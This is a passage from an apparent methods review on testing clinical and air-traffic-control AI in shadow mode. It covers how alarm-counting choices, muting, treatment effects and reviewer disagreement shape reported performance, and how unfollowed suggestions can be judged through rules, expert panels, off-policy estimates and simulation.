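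Half the stays in the Philadelphia unit were shorter than two days, but the unit also has a 25-bed section for children who depend on breathing tubes or other technology for long periods. The published results allow a rough estimate of the total number of alarms. P-WIN caught about 72 events, and with a 12-hour refractory period each could have had one or two true alarms. If those were 4% of all alarms, there were roughly 1,800 to 3,600 alarms in 90 days, or 20 to 40 a day. The simple multiplication gives the bottom of that range. To plan staffing, a hospital should divide all the alarms by all the patient-days, or just count the alarms in the log for each day and shift. The people who approve the system's use decide how many alarms are acceptable.

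The team's earlier replay also shows that the method of counting changes the results. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) tested P-WIN on stored records from 2021 and 2022. They first scored it only on the hours before each event and on one random moment from each stay without an event, so each event-free stay could produce at most one false alarm. Two hours ahead, with 80% sensitivity, more than 60% of its alarms were right. They then had it make predictions throughout every stay, as it would in use, and the predictive value per admission was 11%.

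The threshold that caught 80% of events in that replay caught 73% in the live trial. Different scoring may explain some of the drop, since the replay counted any alarm in the 24 hours before an event, while the live trial counted only alarms that came at least an hour before.

### The updated Epic sepsis model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals use it. Two groups besides Dutta's team published validations in 2026.

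*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 hospital visits in the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The model ran live with its scores hidden from August to October 2024, and the team analysed the stored scores afterwards.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits in four American health systems. Clinicians received the new model's alarms, so this was a live test rather than a shadow test. Only the old version ran silently. The team would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alarms for patient care.

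| Test | How the system ran | Predictive value per hospital stay | Predictive value per alarm or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-WIN, Tweedy and colleagues | Live, hidden | 12% | 4% |
| Epic sepsis model, Tuttle and colleagues | Live, hidden | 14.5% | 4% |
| Epic sepsis model, Wong and colleagues | Live, alarms shown | 13% to 26% | 3% to 5% |

The per-prediction figures for the sepsis model count a high score as correct if sepsis followed within a set window, which was 8 hours in the Tufts study and 12 hours in the four-system study. Across the four systems, the model's predictive value was 2% to 4% with a 4-hour window and 13% to 26% when the window was the whole hospital stay.

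Counting by stay also made the model's discrimination look better. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to patients who will develop sepsis. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At Tufts, the AUC was 0.86 when counted by stay and 0.62 when counted by prediction.

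Tuttle and colleagues trace the gap to how the by-stay method picks its scores. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discards everything earlier, including any false alarms. For a patient who didn't, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Half the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while the median stay with sepsis was almost seven days. To pick the scores, the tester also has to know when sepsis began, which is information nobody has at the bedside.

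Long stays can also distort results in the other direction, by lowering a model's measured performance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, replayed a different sepsis model on stored records of 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. When they used each patient's highest score, patients without sepsis who stayed a long time tended to have high scores by chance. Comparing patients over similar lengths of time raised the AUC by 0.08 for the same model and patients.

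### What muting does to the results

Staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore them, so hospitals often mute a system for some hours after each alarm. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour muting rule greatly reduced the number of alarms, but the predictive value stayed low. The Berlin replay suggests why. At 80% sensitivity and without muting, the model raised 0.74 alarms an hour for patients with sepsis and 0.55 for the others. A four-hour muting rule cut both rates by about three quarters, to 0.18 and 0.14. The unit would be much quieter, but an alarm would still be weak evidence that a patient had sepsis.

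When Tuttle and colleagues modelled muting the Tufts system for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early alarms, and these can silence the alarms that would have come just before onset. For example, an alarm nine hours before onset counts as false because it falls outside the eight-hour window for a correct alarm, and it also mutes the system until one hour before onset.

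Muting changes only which of the model's scores reach anybody, so the 0.53 doesn't mean that the scores got worse. The figure also depends on the choice of window. A doctor might have been glad of the alarm at nine hours, and a ten-hour window would have counted it as true. Still, the result means that a hospital that tests a model without muting and then adds a muting rule at launch can't expect the same performance.

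Muting also complicates the choice of threshold. A threshold that is easier to cross normally produces more false alarms. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), which evaluates warnings of low blood sugar, points out that this need not hold with a refractory period, because an extra early alarm can suppress a later one. Testers should therefore log every score and apply the muting rule and the threshold together. They can try several combinations on the same hidden data, provided they confirm the chosen one on new data.

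### When ordinary care prevents the event

Doctors still treat their patients even if nobody sees the alarms. Suppose a hidden system raises an alarm about a patient who is heading for a cardiac arrest. A nurse notices that the patient looks grey, a doctor gives fluids and antibiotics, and the arrest never happens. The alarm was correct about the danger, but it is counted as false because the record shows no arrest.

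Treatment can lower an alarm's measured predictive value a good deal. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would have an arrest without treatment. If staff spot 20 of those 30 in time and treat them successfully, the record will contain 10 arrests, giving a predictive value of 10% instead of 30%. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) used simulated patients to show that effective treatment makes a model seem to exaggerate risk if the model predicts what will happen without treatment. The effect is greatest when doctors mainly treat the patients at highest risk, as they usually do.

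The 10% is still worth knowing because it measures how often alarms in a hidden test precede events that happen despite ordinary care. A hospital adding a system to that care has good reason to ask about the 10 patients whom it failed. An alarm would have added least to what staff knew about the 20 patients they rescued unaided. The 10% becomes misleading when people read it as the share of flagged patients who were in danger.

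A hidden test also does not show how many events the system would prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) shows that if a system stops after its first alarm about a patient, the number of true alarms is an upper limit on the number of events it could prevent. The actual number depends on how well treatment works when started at the time of the alarm, which a hidden test does not measure.

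Statisticians have tried to estimate what would have happened without treatment. The simplest method is to leave out everyone who was treated, but Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that this works only if treatment was given at random. Otherwise it removes the sickest patients. A better method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. In their simulations, it gave correct answers when treatment was moderately related to risk. It failed when some kinds of patient were always treated, because no untreated patients resembled them, or when doctors acted on something the data didn't include. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) develops the weighting method for patients whose treatment can start at any time during follow-up. Both causes of failure are likely in an emergency, because doctors treat almost every patient who is visibly collapsing and may act on how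 a patient looks before anyone writes it down.

### Other ways to mark the alarm

Testers can ask experts to review the records of patients whose alarms were counted as false. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, did this for a sepsis system they deployed in two emergency departments in San Diego. The system was designed to alert nurses. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of these patients and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. The paper concludes that most of the 50 would have benefited from the alarm.

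The review gives weaker support than that. Both reviewers were authors of the study, and they looked only at patients with alarms. Many emergency patients without alarms presumably had suspected infections too, and if suspected infection counts as the event, the system missed those patients and its sensitivity is lower. The system also partly selected for what the reviewers were looking for, because when a patient's score was in an uncertain middle range, the alarm went off only if a language model found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes. If the doctors had already written down that suspicion, the alarm may have been a nuisance alarm.

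Testers could also count an intermediate sign as the event, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure that recovers with treatment, because the patient was probably in danger. But blood pressure is often one of the system's own inputs, and then they would partly be checking the system against itself. Such signs can also be poor evidence of danger. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,529 patients on two Dutch wards, where staff could see the continuous monitors. The team recorded what it called clinical actions, such as unplanned changes of medication, new diagnoses and calls to specialists. Over the first five days, average vital signs correlated very weakly with these actions, at most 0.056 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Vital signs also change for harmless reasons, such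 as the time of day or physiotherapy.

Peelen and colleagues suggest using clinical actions as an outcome, since effective action can prevent the event that a system is meant to predict. Their data give this some support, because patients with more than 15 actions were 42 times as likely to die, need emergency surgery or move to intensive care as patients with none. Counting treatment as an event would also make the alarm about the grey-looking patient count as correct, because that patient was given antibiotics.

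Most of the tests above already do this to some degree. All four of P-WIN's critical events are treatments, and most definitions of sepsis require that a doctor has ordered antibiotics. This is a weakness because the system's score then depends on the doctors' judgement. An alarm is scored as correct if a doctor treated the patient needlessly, and as false if every doctor missed a real case, which is when the system could have helped most. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition left out any sepsis that nobody treated.

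When staff can see an alarm, their response can help make it count as correct. A doctor who gets a sepsis alarm may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong's team checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis hadn't changed noticeably after the new model was introduced. A shadow test rules this problem out, provided no information about the alarms reaches staff.

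Even in a hidden test, the results depend on how the condition is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the Epic model against three standard definitions of sepsis, which combine signs of organ damage with doctors' orders in different ways. The predictive value was 11.4% under the definition used to train the model, and 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two.

Doctors' suspicions can also influence the system's predictions even when the alarms are hidden. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test, the system may raise an alarm because of the order or its result. That alarm counts as true because it comes before the official onset of sepsis, but it only repeats the doctor's suspicion. To check for this, Dutta's team scored only the predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Leaving out predictions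 made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the same definition, so the result depends on which order testers treat as the first sign of the doctor's suspicion.

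## How is a suggestion judged unsafe when nobody followed it?

The outcome record is seldom enough to judge a hidden suggestion, because it shows only what happened after the doctor's own decision. Suppose a man comes into hospital with a spreading skin infection. A hidden system reads the coded parts of his record, including an empty allergy field, and suggests flucloxacillin, a type of penicillin. But two years ago a nurse wrote in a free-text note that his throat had swollen after a dose of penicillin. The doctor reads the note and gives vancomycin, an unrelated antibiotic. The man recovers, so his outcome record contains no sign that the suggested drug could have killed him.

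The disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, since the log would look much the same if the doctor had overlooked the allergy and the system had caught it. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) accounts for this in its form for comparing language models' treatment plans with those of a breast cancer board. When a model proposes a treatment the board didn't choose, the reviewer has to decide whether the treatment exists and, if so, whether it could still suit this patient. The reviewer also lists anything the model left out.

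Testers can make that kind of judgement by applying fixed safety rules, comparing the suggestion with guidelines, asking a panel of experts, or estimating the result from past cases in which people did what the system suggests. Some can also simulate what would happen if someone followed the suggestion. The case of the man with the skin infection shows what each of the first four methods can miss.

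### Rules and guidelines

A fixed safety rule might set a maximum dose or forbid penicillin for anyone with a recorded penicillin allergy. A computer can apply such rules consistently to every suggestion in the log. But rules catch only the dangers that somebody thought of, and only when the necessary data are in the places the rules check. Here the rule passes the flucloxacillin because the allergy field is empty, and the system missed the allergy for the same reason. Testers can make such shared failures less likely by giving the rules data that the system doesn't use, for instance by searching the notes for drug names near words like "allergic" or "swelling".

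Guidelines cover far more decisions than a list of prohibitions can, but marking suggestions against them can miss unsafe ones. If the local guideline recommends flucloxacillin for skin infections, a suggestion to give it to an allergic patient gets full marks. The guideline will have an exception for allergic patients, but a marker working from the coded data can't tell that it applies. Guidelines can also make a good decision look wrong if the patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed advice given in Kenyan clinics and found that 99% of the guidance matched local guidelines, but 7.8% of the visits had actively harmful recommendations.

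Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, scored guideline agreement and safety separately. They gave three language models 42 invented cases and marked each answer out of 20, using international guidelines and their own unit's consensus. They also called a plan unsafe if any recommendation in it would reasonably lead to serious harm, such as death, the loss of a limb or an avoidable stay in intensive care. The models' average marks ranged from 16.2 to 17.2. Their shares of unsafe plans ranged from 7.1% to 23.8%, though with so few cases these differences could be due to chance.

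The two measures diverged most clearly for acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to an arm or leg. The average mark was 16.5, about the same as for the other conditions, but 8 of the 15 plans were unsafe. On six occasions, the models proposed actively rewarming the limb. A long, otherwise sensible plan loses few marks for one dangerous line. Each extra mark roughly halved the odds that a plan was unsafe, but a high average can't rule out a dangerous recommendation that the system makes repeatedly.

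### Expert panels and the grading of harm

Expert reviewers can understand what the nurse's note means for the prescription only if the testers give them the whole record. If they get the same coded summary as the system, they will probably approve the flucloxacillin too. Reviewers need to know more than the system did, even if that seems unfair to the system, because they are judging what would have happened to the patient.

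Experts can also grade how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. A swollen throat can kill, and a man who has had one reaction may well have another. If the note had mentioned only a mild rash in childhood, the worst possible result would be the same but much less likely. Testers should record the two grades separately, because a hospital may want to respond differently to a small chance of death and a large chance of an upset stomach.

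*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) combines benefit, harm and severity in one scale. The researchers started with 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered the details to protect the patients. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, for a total of 4,249 after duplicates were merged. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A rating of 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm, and 9 means failing to take it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 stand for moderate harm, 3 and 7 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for actions whose value is uncertain.

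The team could then check any model's advice against the rated list. Across 20 recent language models and 4 specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The team also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures come from ratings of written advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as the rate at which patients would be harmed.

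### What a suggestion leaves out

An adviser that recommends nothing never proposes a harmful action, so all the harm in that 37% comes from omissions. Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors by real systems. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful actions and harmful omissions separately, and found that the two models with the least harmful actions, GPT-5.2 and Opus, still had substantial scores for harmful omissions. A test that counted only harmful actions would have ranked them safest.

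Leaving out needed care can be as serious as recommending the wrong drug. The unsafe plans in the vascular study included one that left out anticoagulation for a limb with a blocked blood vessel and one that failed to recommend intensive care for a patient who needed blood pressure support. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* describes a study in which 16% of GPT-4's recommendations for 44 real patients were potentially harmful. Some proposed antibiotics that would not have worked, and others left out a procedure to remove the source of the infection. In another study it covers, most errors were missing heart scans.

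Testers can catch omissions by listing the necessary actions for each case beforehand, as Wu's team did. But the list has to be realistic. Many of the omissions in that study concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it.

How much an omission matters depends on what the advice is for. A doctor who asks for a complete plan may take a missing test to mean that the patient doesn't need it, but one who asks for a second opinion on a single drug doesn't expect the advice to cover everything. Reviewers of a shadow test will often find in the log that the doctor ordered the missing test anyway. This isn't evidence that the omission was harmless, because the doctor had not seen the system's plan and could not have relied on it.

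### Estimating the result from past cases

Doctors don't all treat similar patients the same way, so some past patients will have received the treatment that the system now suggests. Their outcomes are evidence of that treatment's effects. Off-policy evaluation uses those outcomes to estimate how patients would fare under the system's policy (its way of choosing actions) instead of the doctors'.

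Suppose a system would give a mild antibiotic to everyone with a certain infection. The records cover 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones. Doctors gave the mild antibiotic to 80 of the mild cases, of whom 4 got worse, and to 20 of the severe cases, of whom 6 got worse. That makes 10 bad outcomes in the 100 patients who received it, or 10%. But the system would give it to severe cases much more often than the doctors did, so the estimate has to be reweighted. The 20 severe cases who received it represent all 100 severe cases, so each counts five times. The 80 mild cases represent all 100 mild ones, so each counts 1.25 times. The estimate becomes 35 bad outcomes in 200 patients, or 17.5%.

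Six patients account for 30 of those 35 bad outcomes. If three of those patients had recovered, the estimate would have dropped to 10%. The estimate depends more heavily on a few patients when doctors less often did what the system suggests.

Off-policy evaluation, like the weighting methods for alarms, fails when no comparable patients received the action or when doctors acted on something missing from the data. The man with the allergy illustrates both problems. Among past patients with a skin infection and an empty allergy field, those who received flucloxacillin probably did well, partly because doctors had read the notes and given the allergic patients something else. The estimate would therefore make flucloxacillin look safe for him. If the testers added the notes to the data, they would find few or no patients with such a note who had received the drug. The method would then fail for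 lack of comparable patients, but the testers would know that it had failed.

Even a good estimate is an average over many patients, so it is better suited to comparing two versions of a system than to judging a single prescription. Joshi and colleagues recommend these methods but describe them as largely unknown, under-used or not widely accepted in medicine.

### Antibiotic choices in 493 admissions

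*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to compare a language model's prescriptions with doctors'. It covered 493 admissions to the internal medicine department of a Bucharest emergency hospital between 2020 and 2024. All the patients had received antibiotics within 24 hours, generally before anyone could know which bacterium was responsible. The team gave GPT-5.2 coded data from those 24 hours and a summary of local antibiotic resistance, and asked it what to prescribe.

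The rules concerned three groups of powerful antibiotics that hospitals try to save for patients who need them, because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. The groups were carbapenems, drugs active against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus*. A prescription or suggestion broke the rules if it included one of these drugs without a recorded reason, such as severe illness or an earlier resistant infection. The doctors' prescriptions broke the rules in 84 admissions (17.0%), and the model's suggestions did in 24 (4.9%). These counts include 76 admissions where only the doctors' prescriptions broke the rules and 16 where only the model's suggestions did.

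Antonie and colleagues call their study a shadow-mode evaluation, but they ran the model on past cases. They sent all the requests in under 17 minutes on 7 February 2026, long after the patients had been treated, using data that one investigator had copied from the records by hand. The study therefore can't show whether the same data would be complete and available when a doctor has to prescribe. Some signs of severe illness may have entered the record after the first dose, so the model may have had information the doctor didn't. The resistance summaries covered whole years and could include bacteria that the laboratory found months after a patient's admission. Antonie and colleagues propose a live, hidden pilot as the next step, partly to find out whether a hospital can reliably capture allergies and the information needed to adjust doses for kidney disease.

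Their rules covered neither of these. The team also kept free-text notes out of the model's input to protect privacy, so the nurse's note about the swollen throat would not have reached the model. Under these rules, flucloxacillin for the allergic man would count as a good choice. The doctor's vancomycin, a drug against MRSA, would count as a violation without a record of earlier MRSA.

The rules also penalise only the use of powerful drugs, not failure to treat. A system that recommended no antibiotic for any of the 493 patients would have had no violations. GPT-5.2 recommended no antibiotic for five patients whose doctors had prescribed one. None of the five had a recorded sign of severe illness or resistance risk, but the paper warns against concluding that withholding treatment would have been safe. The study can't show how often the model would treat patients who need no antibiotic,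 because the team left out anyone whose doctor hadn't prescribed one.

According to the paper, its result shows closeness to a set of rules, not that the model is safer or better than the doctors. A model may do well partly because it tends to repeat textbook advice and the rules come from similar advice. Doctors may also have had good reasons, not recorded in any coded field, for choosing a stronger drug.

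The study's laboratory results give more direct evidence about suggestions nobody followed, because a laboratory can test a patient's bacteria against drugs the patient never received. In the 158 admissions with usable results, the model's choice would have been active against the bacterium in 110, and the doctors' choice was active in 97. This favours the model, but the 158 are not typical of the 493, since doctors take more samples from some patients than from others and not every sample grows anything. The test also covers only one way a prescription can go wrong. Flucloxacillin might have been active against the allergic man's bacteria and still have been unsafe for him.

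### A tumour board that decided first and looked afterwards

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), experts judged AI advice on current patients. A tumour board is a meeting where surgeons, radiologists, cancer doctors and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. At the University Medical Center in Mainz, the team gave the case documents for 17 patients to two small language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, running on an ordinary laptop. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. After reaching a decision, the board saw both models' recommendations and could change its decision.

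The outputs were therefore hidden only until the board decided. After that they could influence treatment, so the test was not in shadow mode throughout. The ethics committee required the board to decide first, and allowed changes only where a model's output identified something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This happened in one of the 17 cases, when gemma-3-12b's output included a scan finding that nobody had followed up.

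Board members also said whether each recommendation was potentially hazardous, meaning that it "could directly or indirectly cause harm to the patient if followed". They said yes in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) for gemma-3-12b and 14 of 83 (17%) for gpt-oss-20b. A typical recommendation had about six ratings, so 27% of ratings could mean that most members objected to a few recommendations or that one or two objected to nearly all of them.

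Gemma-3-12b had the higher hazard rate even though it agreed with the board more often on whether to try to cure the patient or ease symptoms (16 cases, against 10 for gpt-oss-20b). In its other seven cases, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation and asked for more examinations, often a PET-CT scan. Some board members criticised these requests, which can delay needed treatment, though they may seem less dangerous than a wrong treatment. The errors members described included recommending further treatment for patients without risk factors and no further treatment for patients with them.

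The order of events helped in judging suggestions because the board's own decision was free of the models' influence, and the people who judged the advice had just discussed the patient in detail. But they knew that the advice came from a model, and they had just agreed on their own plan, which may have made them judge alternatives more harshly.

### Language-model advice recorded live and hidden

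Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, recorded hidden advice on a much larger scale. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that sends parts of the patient's record to a language model during the visit. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating, with a reason and a suggested action. From January to April 2025, about half of Penda's clinicians could see this output. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode during 18,990 visits. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in it.

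Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits from both groups. They found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last treatment rating was red, and in 33.6% where it was green. The ratings were therefore somewhat informative about treatment quality, though a green rating on a visit with a treatment error is a missed warning. Error rates for the choice of diagnostic tests were about the same whatever the colour.

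But the physicians graded what the clinicians had done, not what the tool had suggested. The tool can correctly give a bad prescription a red rating and still suggest a worse one. Shashikumar and colleagues also ran a language-model system live with its output hidden, but theirs raises sepsis alarms and doesn't propose treatment. Neither study had reviewers grade the safety of hidden treatment suggestions. Reviewers could do this with Penda's log by judging a random sample of the hidden suggestions, each against the full record of the visit.

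A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had experts grade the advice itself, although clinicians could see it. Of 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, the panel rated 11 as unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 as somewhat so. The unsafe rate is therefore 1.1%, or 4.2% if the "somewhat" ratings are counted. Because the sample contained only red alerts, it could not reveal cases where the system should have warned the clinician and didn't.

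### When reviewers disagree

Any reported rate of unsafe suggestions depends on the reviewers, who often disagree. In the Penda study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits after receiving detailed training and worked examples of each grade. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two physicians each find treatment errors in half the visits, a kappa of 0.22 means they agree on about 61% of visits, compared with 50% by chance.

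Wu and colleagues report much higher agreement but use a looser test, with 95.5% of the ratings for appropriate and inappropriate actions falling within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The doctors largely agreed on whether to take an action, but it is less certain how far they agreed on how dangerous a mistake would be. Partly for this reason, the team counted harm as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

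The number of reviewers who must object before a suggestion counts as unsafe can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose a log contains 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are unsafe. Three reviewers work independently, and each recognises 80% of the unsafe suggestions and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. If all three must object, the reported rate is about 2.6%. If two objections are enough, it is 5.2%, and if one is enough, it is 18.5%. The middle figure is close to the true rate of 5% only because the unsafe suggestions missed and the safe ones wrongly counted happen to roughly offset each other.

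Published rates differ in the rule for counting, in the definition of harm and in what the reviewers counted:

| Study | What the rate counts | When it counts as unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijetunga and colleagues | Whole treatment plans | Panel agrees that serious harm would reasonably follow | 7.1% to 23.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases | All three doctors rated the potential harm as severe | 2.9% to 24.6% |
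| Buhr and colleagues | Single ratings by board members | The member thinks the advice could cause harm | 17% and 27% |
| *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* | Outputs with red alerts | Panel gives one of the two worst of five grades | 4.2% |

A lower figure in this table is not evidence that a system is safer. The share of plans judged unsafe also tends to rise with the length of the advice, because one bad recommendation makes the whole plan unsafe. In the vascular study, the odds of an unsafe plan rose by about 35% with every extra 100 words.

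Reviewers can settle on a single answer through discussion and still be unsure of it. Wijetunga's four reviewers scored the plans together, to mirror how their unit decides difficult cases, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed working alone. In Mainz, the questionnaires were anonymous and often incomplete, which ruled out a formal measure of agreement. Testers can avoid both problems by having reviewers grade the suggestions separately first and reporting those grades alongside the panel's final decision.

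A language model can grade a whole log cheaply, but it doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 agreed with Penda's physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, but their agreement with each other was low. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as the model behind AI Consult and may share some of its mistakes.

The grades are more informative if the same reviewers also grade the human decisions, without knowing which came from the AI, as in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*. Strict reviewers will find more fault with both, so the difference between the two rates will depend less on their strictness than either rate does. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* compared a chatbot's antibiotic advice with that of a hospital's specialist team in this way, using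 one scale for both. The evaluators rated 63% of the chatbot's treatment recommendations as optimal, compared with 94% of the team's. For the choice of treatment, they rated 8% of the chatbot's answers as harmful or inadequate and none of the team's, which makes the 8% harder to attribute to strict grading.

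## What if following the advice would have changed everything that came next?

Experts can grade a hidden prescription by reading one patient's record. Instructions to aircraft are harder to grade one at a time, because each instruction changes the traffic before the next one is given. Suppose a hidden AI suggests that an aircraft climb, and the controller, who can't see the suggestion, leaves the aircraft where it is. A few minutes later, the AI may be advising on a situation that its own advice would have prevented. Any trouble the climb would have caused also never appears in the real traffic.

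### A climb that never happened

In the UK's high-level airspace, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than both limits unless somebody acts.

Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 34,000 feet. At noon, the hidden AI suggests a climb to 36,000 feet to save fuel, but the controller leaves A at 34,000. At 12:10, aircraft B appears 40 nautical miles ahead, flying west along the same line. Each aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so the gap shrinks by 16 a minute. It will reach 5 nautical miles after 35 ÷ 16 minutes, or about 2 minutes and 11 seconds. Whether this is dangerous depends on B's altitude and on whether A climbed:

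| B's altitude | A stays at 34,000 feet (what really happened) | A climbs to 36,000 feet (what the AI suggested) |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 feet | 2,000 feet apart, no conflict | Same altitude, conflict |
| 34,000 feet | Same altitude, conflict | 2,000 feet apart, no conflict |

If the AI tracks the traffic as though everyone had followed its advice, it will record A at 36,000 feet. If B is at 36,000 feet, the AI warns of a conflict that doesn't exist. If B is at 34,000 feet, it gives no warning, although the real aircraft are about two minutes from losing separation.

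Giving the AI fresh radar positions corrects its traffic data but causes other problems for the testers. Because A hasn't climbed, the AI may suggest the climb again at every radar update. Updates come about every 6 seconds, so if the controller doesn't act for two minutes, the log could contain 20 copies of one suggestion. The AI may also warn of a conflict that the controller already plans to solve in another way. And with B at 36,000 feet, the testers could miss a mistaken suggestion. The climb would have put A in B's path, but the real A passes safely underneath, so the log contains no conflict.

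With B at 36,000 feet, the conflict is a false alarm about the real aircraft, but it may point to a real flaw in the advice. The advice may still have been sound, because an AI that was actually in charge might have moved A again before the two aircraft met. To find out, testers need some way to play out what would have happened if the AI's advice had been followed.

### Judging only the first suggestion

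The simplest way to avoid this problem is to score only the AI's first suggestion in each situation, because following it could have changed the situation that later suggestions respond to. This works best when an action's consequences appear within seconds, as they often do in driving.

Suppose a car in a silent driving test is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the hidden software decides to brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the driver keeps going at the same speed. After one second, the car is 3 metres ahead of where braking would have put it, and after two seconds it is 12 metres ahead. The sensors are now recording the view from a car that didn't brake, so testers should judge the first decision to brake and treat later braking commands for the same obstacle as part of it.

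The driver's actions help show whether the braking was needed. If the driver neither braked nor steered, and the car drove through the exact spot where the software had detected an obstacle, nothing was there and braking would have been unnecessary. Air traffic control has no equivalent check, because leaving aircraft A at 34,000 feet doesn't show what it would have met at 36,000.

Other cases on the road are less clear. If the driver swerved around a pedestrian, the lack of a crash doesn't mean the software was wrong to call for braking. If a child ran clear with half a metre to spare, braking may have been justified even though the driver did nothing. When the driver braked and the software didn't, the software didn't necessarily miss a hazard, since the driver may only have been slowing for a turning. The recording also can't show whether unwanted braking would have made the car behind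 run into this one. To find that out, testers need a simulation that includes the driver behind.

Air traffic controllers often solve a conflict in several steps, such as turning an aircraft off its route and later sending it back. A test that judges only the first suggestion would miss mistakes in the later steps. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe such a mistake by an experimental AI controller called Hawk. Human controllers watching it handle simulated traffic couldn't understand why it kept giving headings to one aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, which they called "over controlling".

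### Resetting to reality

Testers can track the effects of the AI's advice for longer by letting the AI direct simulated copies of the real aircraft. At set intervals, they move every copy back to the position of its real aircraft and start again. This keeps the simulated traffic from drifting far from the real traffic.

But a reset also erases the consequences of the advice. Suppose the testers reset every five minutes. The copy of A climbs soon after noon, drops back at 12:05, and climbs again when the AI repeats its suggestion. At 12:10, another reset returns it to 34,000 feet just as B appears, so the testers never see how the AI would have handled the conflict its climb created. A 15-minute interval would include the moment when the aircraft meet, but the result would depend more on the accuracy of the simulation. Resets also keep giving the AI traffic that human controllers have put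 in order, so it rarely has to fix problems it caused.

Frequent resets are better suited to checking the simulation itself. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that predicts where an aircraft will go, measures the error, and then returns the prediction to the recorded position. It does this both every 6 seconds and at each new instruction from the controller. An error that builds up within 6 seconds can involve at most one instruction, which makes the cause easier to find. The longer interval shows how far the prediction drifts over the time a controller normally leaves between instructions.

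### Playing the advice out in a digital twin

A digital twin, a simulation kept in sync with a real system, lets testers follow the advice in simulation for as long as they like. Project Bluebird has built one for the airspace over England and Wales that the London Area Control Centre manages. The project's partners are NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter.

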